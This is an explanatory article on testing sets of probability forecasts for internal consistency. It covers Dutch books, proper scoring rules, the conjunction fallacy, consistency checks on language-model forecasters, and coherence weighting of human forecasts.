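# Coherence checks on forecasts: testing sets of probabilities for internal consistency

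## What makes a set of forecasts coherent, and what incoherence costs

A coherence check tests whether several probability forecasts are consistent with one another. It doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so anyone can run it as soon as the forecasts appear, even when the questions concern the 2050s. Psychologists were running such tests on people in the 1970s. Researchers now also run them on prediction markets, where traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens, and on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The theory predates all of these uses and owes most to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

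Suppose exactly one of two parties, A and B, must win an election, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance. Either forecast might be reasonable alone, but together they are inconsistent, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. We can see this before the votes are counted.

An *event* is anything that will turn out either true or false, such as "party A wins", and its *probability* is a number from 0 to 1. The *complement* of an event occurs exactly when the event does not. If either party A or party B must win, "party B wins" is the complement of "party A wins", so the two probabilities must sum to 1. A *partition* is a set of events of which exactly one must occur, such as the victories of five candidates for one seat, and its probabilities must also sum to 1. Events are *nested* when one implies the next. A ceasefire by June is also a ceasefire by December, so the probability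 for December must be at least as high as the probability for June. A *conditional forecast* is the probability of one event if another occurs. Multiplying it by the probability of that other event gives the probability that both occur. Someone who gives a recession a 50% chance, and the government's defeat an 80% chance if there is a recession, must therefore give a 40% chance to both happening. The government's defeat, with or without a recession, must then get at least 40%.

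All these rules follow from the requirement that a single probability distribution yield every forecast in the set. A set that meets this requirement is *coherent*. A probability distribution gives each possible combination of events a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to 1, and an event's probability is the total weight of the combinations in which it occurs. Many distributions may fit, since a handful of forecasts rarely determines every weight, but one is enough. Checking the whole set matters because comparing forecasts two at a time can miss a fault. If three candidates for one seat are each given a 40% chance, any two of the forecasts are consistent, but all three sum to 120%, which exceeds the maximum of 100%.

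### The cost in bets

De Finetti measured the cost of incoherence by treating each probability as a price. Take a claim that pays 1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise, and suppose the forecaster will buy or sell it at the stated probability. If the forecast is conditional, both sides cancel the bet when the condition is not met. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning. A bettor can sell the forecaster both claims at 0.60, collect 1.20, and pay out 1 whichever party wins, for a sure profit of 0.20. Two claims of size 1 make a total stake of 2, so the profit is 0.10 per unit staked. If the forecaster had given each party 40%, the bettor would have bought both claims for 0.80 and collected 1.

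A *Dutch book* is a set of bets at the forecaster's own odds that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. A finite set of forecasts is open to a Dutch book if and only if it is incoherent, a theorem that goes back to de Finetti (1937) in *La prévision*. If the forecasts are coherent, they all come from a single probability distribution. Every bet at the forecaster's odds has an average profit of zero under that distribution, so no set of bets can lose in every outcome. The theorem is useful as a test because the converse also holds, so a bettor can construct a Dutch book against any incoherent set of forecasts. Andrews (2026) draws the consequence in *Revealed Rationality* that a set of forecasts that admits no Dutch book has passed every test of probabilistic consistency that anyone could apply to the same numbers.

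Whether a sure loss makes incoherent beliefs irrational is a separate, much older dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects serious objections. The forecaster can decline to bet. A clumsy bookmaker could take the wrong side of every bet and give the incoherent forecaster a sure gain. Someone who has no idea whether a hard logical claim is true may sensibly give it a probability of 0.5, though any probability below 1 for a logical truth invites a sure loss. A coherence check can avoid the first two objections because it uses bets only to measure incoherence, and no money changes hands. The third has some force when the link between two questions is hard to see, but little against the ceasefire forecasts, where the link is obvious because June comes before December.

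To turn the bets into a measure, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, look for the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee with a limited stake. Number the events *i* and the possible combinations of events *j*. Let *M<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if event *i* occurs in combination *j* and 0 if it does not, let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the stated probability, and let *b<sub>i</sub>* be the stake on event *i*, negative for a bet against it. The guaranteed profit is then

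$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in combination *j*. The minimum gives the worst case, and the maximum is taken over all ways of placing the bets. Stakes are capped because doubling every bet doubles the profit, so any guaranteed profit could otherwise grow without limit. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, although the number of combinations can grow fast as events are added. For the election, the best plan is to stake half a unit against each party, which yields a profit of 0.10 either way.

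The same figure is also the distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any single forecast. The 60/60 forecaster, for example, has to move both numbers by 0.10, to 50/50. The two quantities agree for the following reason. For any coherent set *q*, the bettor's average profit under the distribution behind *q* is the sum of *b<sub>i</sub>*(*q<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>*), which cannot exceed the largest gap between *q* and *p* when the stakes total 1. A guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average profit, so no bettor can guarantee more than the distance to the nearest coherent set. The minimax theorem of game theory shows that some set of bets guarantees exactly that amount.

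Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a language model's forecasts of a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each of the first two bets and sells a third of a unit of the third at these probabilities makes about 0.011 whatever the return is. Raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third by about 0.011 each removes the conflict.

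The measure counts only the bettor's worst case, so it can be much smaller than what the bettor might win. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.50 to a ceasefire by June and 0.40 to a ceasefire by December. A bettor who sells half a unit on June and buys half a unit on December gains 0.05 if the ceasefire comes by June or has not come by December, and 0.55 if it comes in between, so the guaranteed profit is 0.05. The measure also depends on which questions the forecaster answered, because adding a question can raise it but never lower it.

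### The cost in accuracy

Incoherence also worsens the scores of forecasters who never bet. The usual score for probabilities is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For a set of forecasts, adding the squared differences is more convenient than averaging them, and Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, call the sum the penalty.

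The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. Predd and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.6 chance. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, while reporting 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, reporting 0.65 would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

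Their theorem holds for every continuous proper scoring rule, including the logarithmic score. For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible outcome, and no other set does at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. In the election, the forecasts (0.6, 0.6) incur a penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever party wins, so switching to (0.5, 0.5), which incurs 0.50, guarantees a small improvement. The theorem does not extend to improper rules. Under the plain-difference rule, both pairs incur a penalty of 1 in either outcome, and no coherent pair has a lower penalty than (0.6, 0.6) in both.

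The proof is geometric. Each way the election can go is a point, (1, 0) if A wins and (0, 1) if B wins. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these points, which form the straight line between them. With more events, they fill a many-sided solid that is convex, meaning it contains the whole line between any two of its points. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the point for what actually happened. The perpendicular from (0.6, 0.6) to the line lands on (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02, so by Pythagoras moving the forecast there lowers the penalty by 0.02 whoever wins. In the general case, the angle at the landing point is a right angle or wider, so the penalty falls by at least the squared distance moved. Moving a forecast to the nearest coherent one is called *projection*, and it is also a practical way to repair forecasts. For other proper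 rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a generalised distance for which the same inequality holds.

No rival set of forecasts can beat a coherent set in the same way. A rival that scored at least as well in every outcome would also score at least as well on average under the forecaster's own distribution, and a proper scoring rule excludes that.

More than one coherent set of forecasts may be better than a given incoherent set. Predd and colleagues compare two forecasts for a pair of nested events. The table below recasts the events as a ceasefire by June and a ceasefire by December. The incoherent forecaster gives 0.95 to June and 0.55 to December. The last column adds the projection of that forecast, which is 0.75 for both dates.

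| What happens | Penalty for (0.95, 0.55) | Penalty for (0.60, 0.90) | Penalty for (0.75, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire by June | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Ceasefire between June and December | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| No ceasefire by December | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent forecasts beat the incoherent one in every row. Coherence doesn't determine which of the two is better, because that depends on when the ceasefire comes.

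Later work has examined how much the theorem needs to assume. The original proof covers only rules that add up a separate score for each event. Pruss (2021) recounts in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* that he and Nielsen each proved a version without that restriction, after an earlier attempt by Pettigrew turned out to have flaws. Pruss then found the weakest condition that can replace continuity, and built an artificial, discontinuous proper rule that fails it. These results don't change how the theorem applies to the scores that forecasters use in practice.

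The theorem guarantees that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set does better, but this guarantee doesn't apply to most coherent sets. The forecasts (0.1, 0.9) are coherent, yet if party A wins they incur a penalty of 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, about three times that of the incoherent 60/60. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example: a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150% is coherent on any set of questions. Coherence rules out only the kind of error that is visible without knowing the outcome, so a coherent forecaster may still know nothing about the election.

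### Why people break the rules

People break even the simplest of these rules. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 undergraduates as a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who was single, outspoken and deeply concerned with social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description cannot be more probable, yet 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman call this the *conjunction fallacy* and attribute it to representativeness, meaning that people judge how well a description fits their picture of Linda and report that as a probability. When the researchers reduced the sketch to "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

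Experts also break the rule that two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. Physicians did so in 91% of direct comparisons when ranking a patient's likely symptoms. At a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average (a geometric mean). Another group gave 0.47% to both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. No participant saw both questions, so the incoherence is between groups, and some analysts might have caught the conflict had they seen the questions side by side.

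The rate of the conjunction fallacy depends on the setting. In one version, 57% of respondents still made the error when the wording "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" was used to keep them from reading "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". The rate was 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports significantly fewer violations when participants had mild incentives, and far fewer when they could consult one another. But payment does not reliably reduce the error. In a dice game based on the same principle, Tversky and Kahneman found that 65% of students playing for real payoffs chose the inferior bet, compared with 62% of those playing hypothetically.

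A different fault appears when people judge the parts of a partition one at a time and their probabilities sum to more than 1. Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so the same event seems likelier when its description spells out the parts. In their theory, a judged probability is the support for a hypothesis divided by the combined support for it and its alternative. Suppose three candidates are equally strong, each with a support of 1. If people give "one of the others wins" a support of only 1.5 instead of 2, each candidate gets 1/2.5, or 0.4, and the probabilities sum to 1.2. With two candidates, the alternative is a single named rival whose support is counted in full, so the judgments sum to 1. The 60/60 forecaster is therefore not the typical human case, and under the theory the excess should appear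 with longer lists. Evidence that fits several of the hypotheses at once makes the excess larger.

The probabilities people assign to the parts of a partition can also sum to less than 1. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz report conditions under which this happens, and they attribute sums both above and below 1 to differences in how much supporting evidence people call to mind.

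## Building a check: related questions, elicitation and scoring

Suppose two governments are negotiating a treaty, and a forecaster answers five questions about it on the same morning.

| Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| The governments sign by June | 0.40 |
| They do not sign by June | 0.65 |
| They ratify the treaty, if they sign by June | 0.50 |
| They sign by June and ratify the treaty | 0.30 |
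| They sign by December | 0.35 |

Each probability is plausible alone, but together they conflict in three places. The probabilities of signing and not signing by June sum to 1.05. The probability of signing by June times the probability of ratification given signing is 0.20, but the forecaster gives 0.30 to both happening. Signing by December also has a lower probability than signing by June. The forecasts do satisfy the rule that signing and ratifying together can't be likelier than signing alone.

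Anyone can check five forecasts for coherence by hand, but checking thousands requires many related questions, a fixed way of asking them, and a score that separates serious conflicts from trivial ones.

### Choosing related questions

The table below lists the main relations, with *p* for a stated probability.

| Relation | Condition for coherence | Treaty forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 1.05: fails |
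| Paraphrase (A and B are the same event) | p(A) = p(B) | no such pair |
| Implication (A implies B) | p(A) ≤ p(B) | "sign by June and ratify" implies "sign by December", 0.30 ≤ 0.35: holds |
| Nested deadlines | p(by June) ≤ p(by December) | 0.40 > 0.35: fails |
| Conjunction | max(0, p(A) + p(B) − 1) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B)) | 0.30 ≤ 0.40: holds as far as the forecasts go |
| Disjunction | max(p(A), p(B)) ≤ p(A or B) ≤ min(1, p(A) + p(B)) | no such forecast |
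| Conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 0.20 against 0.30: fails |
| Total probability | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × (1 − p(B)) | too few forecasts |

Nested deadlines are a special case of implication. The other seven relations are among the ten that *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses to test language models. The remaining three are p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B), p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B and not A), and a longer conditional chain that multiplies three probabilities.

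An equation catches any departure, but an inequality can allow such a wide range that almost every answer passes. If the treaty forecaster gave ratification a probability of 0.45, the lower bound on signing and ratifying would be zero, which no forecast can fall below. *JevBench* (2026), a test suite for models that return probabilities instead of text, reports that the lower bound on conjunctions was zero or less in 84% of its tests and the upper bound on disjunctions was 1 or more in 76%. High pass rates on these two checks are therefore weak evidence of coherence. Even the equations can miss a forecaster who answers 50% to everything. Those answers pass the complement, paraphrase and total-probability checks, and only a check such as the conditional one catches them, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

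Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) introduced the idea of testing AI forecasters this way in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They had in mind systems that outperform people. Nobody can grade such a system's answers, but its mistakes may still break consistency rules. They tried the approach on chess positions, legal judgments and forecasts. GPT-4, for example, forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible.

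Paleka and colleagues then automated question production. They took some questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, had language models write others from news articles, and generated another set that resolves by 2028. Questions drawn from the news mostly concern things that happened, so a model also swapped names to vary the answers. For example, it turned a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote the negations, conjunctions and conditional versions, with detailed criteria for resolving each question.

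Combining questions at random produces odd results, such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. For the checks that combine several base questions, a model therefore rated how sensible each of 2,000 candidate combinations was, and the researchers kept the best 200 per check. A final model call rejected sets whose logic did not hold. In an example from its instructions, half the world's population living in Asia in 2050 implies that Asia has at least 3 billion people only if the world has at least 6 billion. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, to write a complement, a partition and a chain of nested events around each question.

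Even so, some apparent conflicts are false alarms caused by mismatched resolution criteria. Suppose a provisional signature counts as signing under the criteria for "sign by June" but not under those for "do not sign by June". If the governments signed provisionally, both questions would resolve yes, so probabilities that sum to 1.05 could be coherent. Such mismatches are easy to create. The title of one sample question in the appendix of Paleka and colleagues is about SpaceX landing people on Mars before 2030, but its criteria allow a landing up to 31 December 2030. A complement based on the title alone would set the deadline a year too early.

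Timing also causes false alarms. A forecaster who gave 0.40 for June on Monday and 0.35 for December on Friday, after the talks broke down, may have been coherent on both days. Forecasts in a check should be made at the same time and from the same information. This is harder to arrange for systems that search the web, because a separate search for each question can find different articles. The resulting conflict between forecasts is real, but it may come from the search rather than the model's reasoning.

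The wording of the questions also affects the results. In *JevBench*, models passed the complement test 7% of the time when a template supplied the negated question, and 42% when the negation used natural phrasing. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities, on the task of choosing which of three labels fits a text. Jev's probabilities for the equivalent statements "the label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average. Its average gap on complement pairs was 0.064, so a good part of that gap may come from the phrasing rather than a failure to handle negation.

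### Asking the questions

Andrews and Sarkar avoided most of these problems by using events whose relations are true by construction. They picked two stocks for each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, giving 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, fifteen models saw the previous 60 daily returns and forecast the next one. That return, measured in standard deviations, can fall in four ranges with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain event. The models gave a probability for each event in a separate session, with no access to their other answers. The researchers chose this format because it resembles ordinary use, where different people ask related questions in separate conversations.

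They then varied how they asked GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the fifteen models, for probabilities. Its mean guaranteed profit, the measure of incoherence from the previous section, was 0.0021 per unit staked. When they asked for all 14 probabilities in a single prompt, the figure fell almost to zero, about what rounding alone would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also lowered it, while pairing loosely related events raised it. Averaging up to five answers to the same question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. Random variation therefore explains little of this model's incoherence.

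Adding one irrelevant sentence from the person requesting the forecast had a far larger effect, in some cases raising incoherence about tenfold. Incoherence rose significantly when the person mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases came from an expression of optimism and the remark "my gut says the probability is around 70%". The gut-feeling remark plausibly has this effect because it pulls every answer towards 70%, including the answers for an event and its complement, which then sum to more than 1.

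Relevant information did not reliably improve coherence either. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its probabilities more coherent, but telling it to count the returns itself made them much less coherent. Giving it a news headline about the company also reduced coherence considerably.

The near-perfect result for joint asking is hard to interpret because a model that sees all 14 events can choose a probability for each of the four ranges and add them up. The totals will then agree even if the four numbers are poor. *Time as Structure* (2026), a study of legal deadlines, reports a small experiment that measures coherence and accuracy separately. Several models answered six linked questions about each of seven cases, such as when the deadline fell and how many days late the claim was. GPT-5.4 contradicted itself in four of the seven cases when asked the questions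 separately and in none when asked them together. Its verdict matched the tribunal's in five cases with separate questions and in four with joint ones. Seven cases are too few to show that joint asking hurts accuracy, but the gain in coherence did not improve accuracy in this experiment.

Asking related questions together also doesn't help every model. When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about a text in one request, in shuffled order, its average complement gap stayed at 0.064. This may be because Jev does not write out any reasoning, though its design is not public.

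Asking questions separately seems to be the better test of whether forecasts rest on one picture of the world, because the forecaster can't adjust the numbers to agree. Even then, Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. In practice, it makes sense to ask the questions the way the forecasts will later be collected. If a company plans to collect all its forecasts in one prompt, a test with separate sessions will overstate how inconsistent they are.

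The result of a coherence check also depends on how one gets the probability from the model. Li and colleagues tried two methods on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. Complement pairs summed to 0.74 on average when they took the probability that the model's first word would be "yes", and to 1.05 when they had the model write down a number.

### Scoring the conflicts

The simplest score is the raw gap, which for a complement pair is how far the two probabilities are from summing to 1. Fluri and colleagues mostly used scores of this kind. Paleka and colleagues object that the raw gap treats the pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) alike, since each misses by 0.10. In the first pair, the two forecasts imply odds of 1 to 1 and 2 to 3 on the event. The odds in the second pair are much further apart, because the direct forecast of 0.89 implies about 8 to 1, while 0.01 for the complement implies 0.99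 for the event, or 99 to 1.

Their alternative imagines that the forecaster runs a market with a logarithmic rule. A trader who moves an event's price from *p* to *p′* earns ln *p′* − ln *p* if the event happens, and ln(1 − *p′*) − ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. The score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For an event with stated probability *p* and a complement with stated probability *n*, it is

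$$V(p,n)=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-n)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,n}\right).$$

In the treaty example, the trader's best move is to shift "sign by June" from 0.40 to about 0.375 and "do not sign by June" from 0.65 to about 0.625. If the governments sign, the trader loses 0.065 on the first question and gains 0.068 on the second. If they do not, the trader gains 0.041 on the first and loses 0.039 on the second. The profit, calculated from unrounded figures, is 0.0027 either way. The stakes need no cap, because the trader's own trades move the prices until no profit is left.

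| Complement pair | Raw gap | Guaranteed profit per unit staked | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.65) | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| (0.50, 0.60) | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| (0.89, 0.01) | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.057 |

The last two pairs have the same guaranteed profit and the same raw gap, but the logarithmic score is more than five times as bad for the last pair. The logarithmic score also uses the same unit for every relation, so a tester can add up the scores from different checks. There is no obvious way to convert between a raw gap in a sum and one in a product.

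Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when it scores 0.01 or more. Some tolerance is necessary because forecasts are noisy. A strict test would reject an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, even though the model may still be useful. The exact threshold is a convention, roughly the score of a forecaster who gives two rival parties 110% between them. Two of the treaty forecaster's three errors are small enough to pass. The complement pair scores 0.003, and the deadline pair scores the same because 0.65 against signing by June implies 0.35 for it, which is also the forecast for December. The conditional conflict fails, at 0.013.

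With their second score, they try to give the tolerance a statistical basis. They model a forecaster who estimates each probability from 400 simulated futures, and flag conflicts too large for the resulting sampling error to explain. They also had to choose the number 400, and picked it so that the two thresholds would roughly agree. Li and colleagues measured the noise directly by asking Jev every question twice. A coherent model whose answers varied between repeats as much as Jev's would show an average complement gap of about 0.013, so most of the observed 0.064 is not noise of that kind. Asking twice doubles the number of queries, but the tolerance is then based on the measured noise of the forecaster under test.

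Forecasters can be ranked by score only if they all answer the same questions, asked in the same way, because extra questions can raise the guaranteed profit. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about two stocks jointly, the mean profit rose by 0.0024, more than GPT-OSS-120B's entire score on the original 14 events. The score also depends on how the questions are related. In their comparison of eight-event sets, those that included every part of one total scored higher than those that spread the parts over several totals, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

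### How often forecasters fail

In 2024, even strong models often failed. The table shows how often two OpenAI models reached the 0.01 threshold in the tests by Paleka and colleagues. The first, o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, answered questions from forecasting sites. The second, GPT-4o, prompted to reason first, answered the questions that resolve by 2028.

| Check | o1-mini | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
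|---|---|---|
| Complement | 58% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 37% |
| Implication | 27% | 7% |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% |
| Disjunction | 48% | 36% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% |
| Total probability | 47% | 35% |

Failure rates are lowest for the implication and conjunction checks, which are both inequalities that leave room for error. The paraphrase check only requires giving the same answer twice, but o1-mini failed it more than half the time.

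Training a model to forecast can reduce some kinds of conflict between its probabilities and increase others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports scores for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the same 2028 questions before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting. The average logarithmic score fell by 75% for conjunctions and by 67% for implications, but rose by 46% for complements, from 0.043 to 0.063.

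By 2026, models differed widely in coherence. Across the fifteen models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the mean guaranteed profit ranged from 0.0021 to 0.1994, with Mistral Small 3.2 the highest. Complements remain a problem on ordinary forecasting questions. Before Yuan and colleagues tried to repair it, a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search had a typical gap of about 0.22 on them.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure in 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student sitting an exam. For fourteen models, the two answers summed to more than 100% on average, by between 4 and 17 points. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average sum was below 100%, by 5 and 8 points respectively. The gap disappeared when the scenario stated the probability. This gap, the sum of the two answers minus 100, shows how far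 a model is from coherence on complements, and in which direction. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive gap optimism and a negative one pessimism, but it does not measure either, because swapping the answers for success and failure leaves it unchanged. For example, a model that gives success 70% and failure 15% scores −15, which counts as pessimism.

They ran two further tests on five of the models. Conjunction errors were rare, at 0% for three models, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. Few of the models would now rate Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although the figures come from only ten sets of questions. The other test adds evidence pointing in one direction over four steps and counts how often the estimate moves the wrong way. In English the rate was 28% to 33%, and for the three models tested in ten languages it ranged from 26% to 47%.

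Only the conjunction errors violate probability axioms, though Cho and Koshiyama class both results as violations. No axiom determines how a piece of evidence should change a forecast. For example, hearing that a student has started extra lessons might reasonably lower the estimate that the student will pass, if schools offer such lessons mainly to students who are struggling. A reversal on this test may well be a mistake about what the evidence means, but it isn't incoherent in the way that giving an event a higher probability of happening by June than by December is.

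## Judging what a coherence score says about accuracy

Most people who run a coherence check want to know whether the forecasts are accurate, and it is easy to read too much into the result. One claim is that more coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate. A narrower claim is that when someone's answers on a single topic, such as the treaty, agree with one another, those answers are more likely to be accurate. A much stronger claim is that making a forecaster coherent makes the forecaster accurate. Testing this requires experiments in which someone corrects the forecasts, which the next section covers. The evidence in this section bears on the first two claims, and it is better for some kinds of question than for others.

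### Evidence from people

Starting in 1987, the psychologists Wright and Ayton and various colleagues compared the coherence of people's probability judgments with their accuracy and found no consistent correlation. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues object that these experiments had too few participants to detect a correlation reliably. They also point out that the accuracy score squared the errors, so errors in opposite directions added up, while the coherence score averaged the raw errors, so they cancelled out. A person whose probabilities for an event and its complement summed to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on the next would have counted as perfectly coherent. Either fault could have hidden a real correlation, but they aren't evidence that one existed.

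Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, suspected that the participants in the early studies were also too alike in skill. They compared undergraduates and ordinary forecasters with *superforecasters*, the top 2% in a series of geopolitical tournaments funded by the US intelligence community. Superforecasters did better on all five problems that required Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given evidence. On a problem about an HIV test, 78% of them came within a percentage point of the right answer, compared with 49% of ordinary forecasters and 44% of undergraduates. Superforecasters who got a problem wrong usually missed by about as much as others who got it wrong. The differences between forecasters may not reflect skill alone, because superforecasters had worked in elite teams while the ordinary forecasters had worked alone and without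 training in probability.

*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) provides the best evidence about individual people. The researchers built a questionnaire, the Coherence Forecasting Scale, with items on topics such as probabilities for two or three outcomes and how a probability should change with the time horizon. In three forecasting tournaments with incentives, people who scored higher on the scale made more accurate forecasts. The scale predicted accuracy better than every other trait or demographic measure the researchers administered.

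The questionnaire tests whether people understand and can apply the rules of probability, but it doesn't measure the coherence of their later forecasts. Someone could get full marks and still give the treaty a 40% chance by June and, having forgotten that answer, 35% by December. The result therefore supports the claim that people who understand probability forecast better, which is close to, but not the same as, the claim that coherent forecasters do. An organisation that already has forecasters' track records should probably use those first. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, report that past accuracy predicts later accuracy better than any other factor, including coherence.

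### Giving coherent people more weight

*Coherence weighting* uses the coherence of the forecasts themselves. It averages several people's forecasts, with more weight on those whose related answers agree. Let *ι<sub>j</sub>* be the distance from person *j*'s answers to the nearest coherent set, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, and let *y<sub>j</sub>* be that person's probability after the move to the coherent set. One common version of the weighted average is

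$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,y_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=e^{-\beta\iota_j}.$$

The number *β* sets how heavily the formula penalises incoherence. When *β* is zero, all forecasters get equal weight. Suppose one forecaster gives party A 0.70 and party B 0.30, while another gives party A 0.50 and party B 0.70. The nearest coherent set to the second pair is 0.40 and 0.60, at a distance of 0.14. With *β* at 10, the first forecaster has a weight of 1 and the second has 0.24. The weighted average for party A, using the second forecaster's adjusted 0.40, is then 0.64, compared with 0.55 under equal weights. With *β* at 100, the second forecaster has almost no weight.

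Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked 58 students about 60 general-knowledge topics. The students gave four probabilities on each topic, such as the probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Adjusting each student's answers to make them coherent, then giving more weight to answers that had been more coherent originally, improved accuracy by up to 30% over the simple average.

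Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data to isolate the effect of the weights. They corrected the answers in both the weighted and the unweighted average, and simulated groups of up to 100 people by drawing students at random. Weighting cut the mean absolute error by at most 21.4% across many combinations of group size and weighting formula, so someone who had to choose a formula in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

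Weighting helped more when the related questions were far apart. One group of students answered the four statements on a topic consecutively, and another cycled through all the other topics between one statement and the next. Students who see the statements together can make the numbers add up, as can models that get all the questions in one prompt. A student who sees them far apart will probably have forgotten the earlier numbers, so the answers will tend to be consistent only if the student knows it was Armstrong and therefore gives 1, 0 and 1.

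Collins and colleagues also weighted each student's answer by the student's coherence on the other 59 topics. This produced almost no reliable improvement when the questions were grouped and a small, erratic one when they were spaced. A student's coherence about the moon landing, for example, was evidence of how accurate their moon landing answers were, but little evidence of their accuracy on other subjects. This supports the claim about single topics and counts somewhat against treating coherence as a general trait, at least for factual knowledge.

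The pattern was different in a statistical task with 2,858 participants. They learned some facts about two species of turtle, such as how common each was and how often each carried a certain gene, then worked out the remaining probabilities. Weighting cut the error by up to 38.0%, and coherence on one part of the task was a more useful guide to accuracy on the other part.

Collins and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing two ways coherence can be linked to accuracy. The link is *causal* in the turtle task, where Bayes' rule determines the right answer, so applying it produces both coherence and accuracy. In the general knowledge task, the link is *diagnostic* because correct answers are consistent with one another, so consistency helps identify people who know them.

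Collins and colleagues expect both routes to matter in forecasting. The diagnostic route is likely to be weaker there than in a quiz, because nobody knows next year's election result the way people know about Armstrong. A well-informed forecaster might give three linked events probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.85, which are much harder to reproduce from memory than 1, 0 and 1. Coherence still seems to indicate something about accuracy, since they cite earlier studies in which coherence weighting improved group forecasts of sports results, economic outcomes and US presidential elections.

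The method works poorly for people who answer 50% to everything. Four participants in the turtle experiments did this, and their answers were coherent but very inaccurate. With *β* at 100, enlarging the simulated groups from 25 to 100 made the average slightly worse in one condition, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these participants. In the general knowledge task, it helped to ignore the complement rule, which a pair of 50% answers satisfies, and instead check that the probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin sum to the probability for either. However, a student who is wrongly certain that it was Aldrin can still pass every coherence check.

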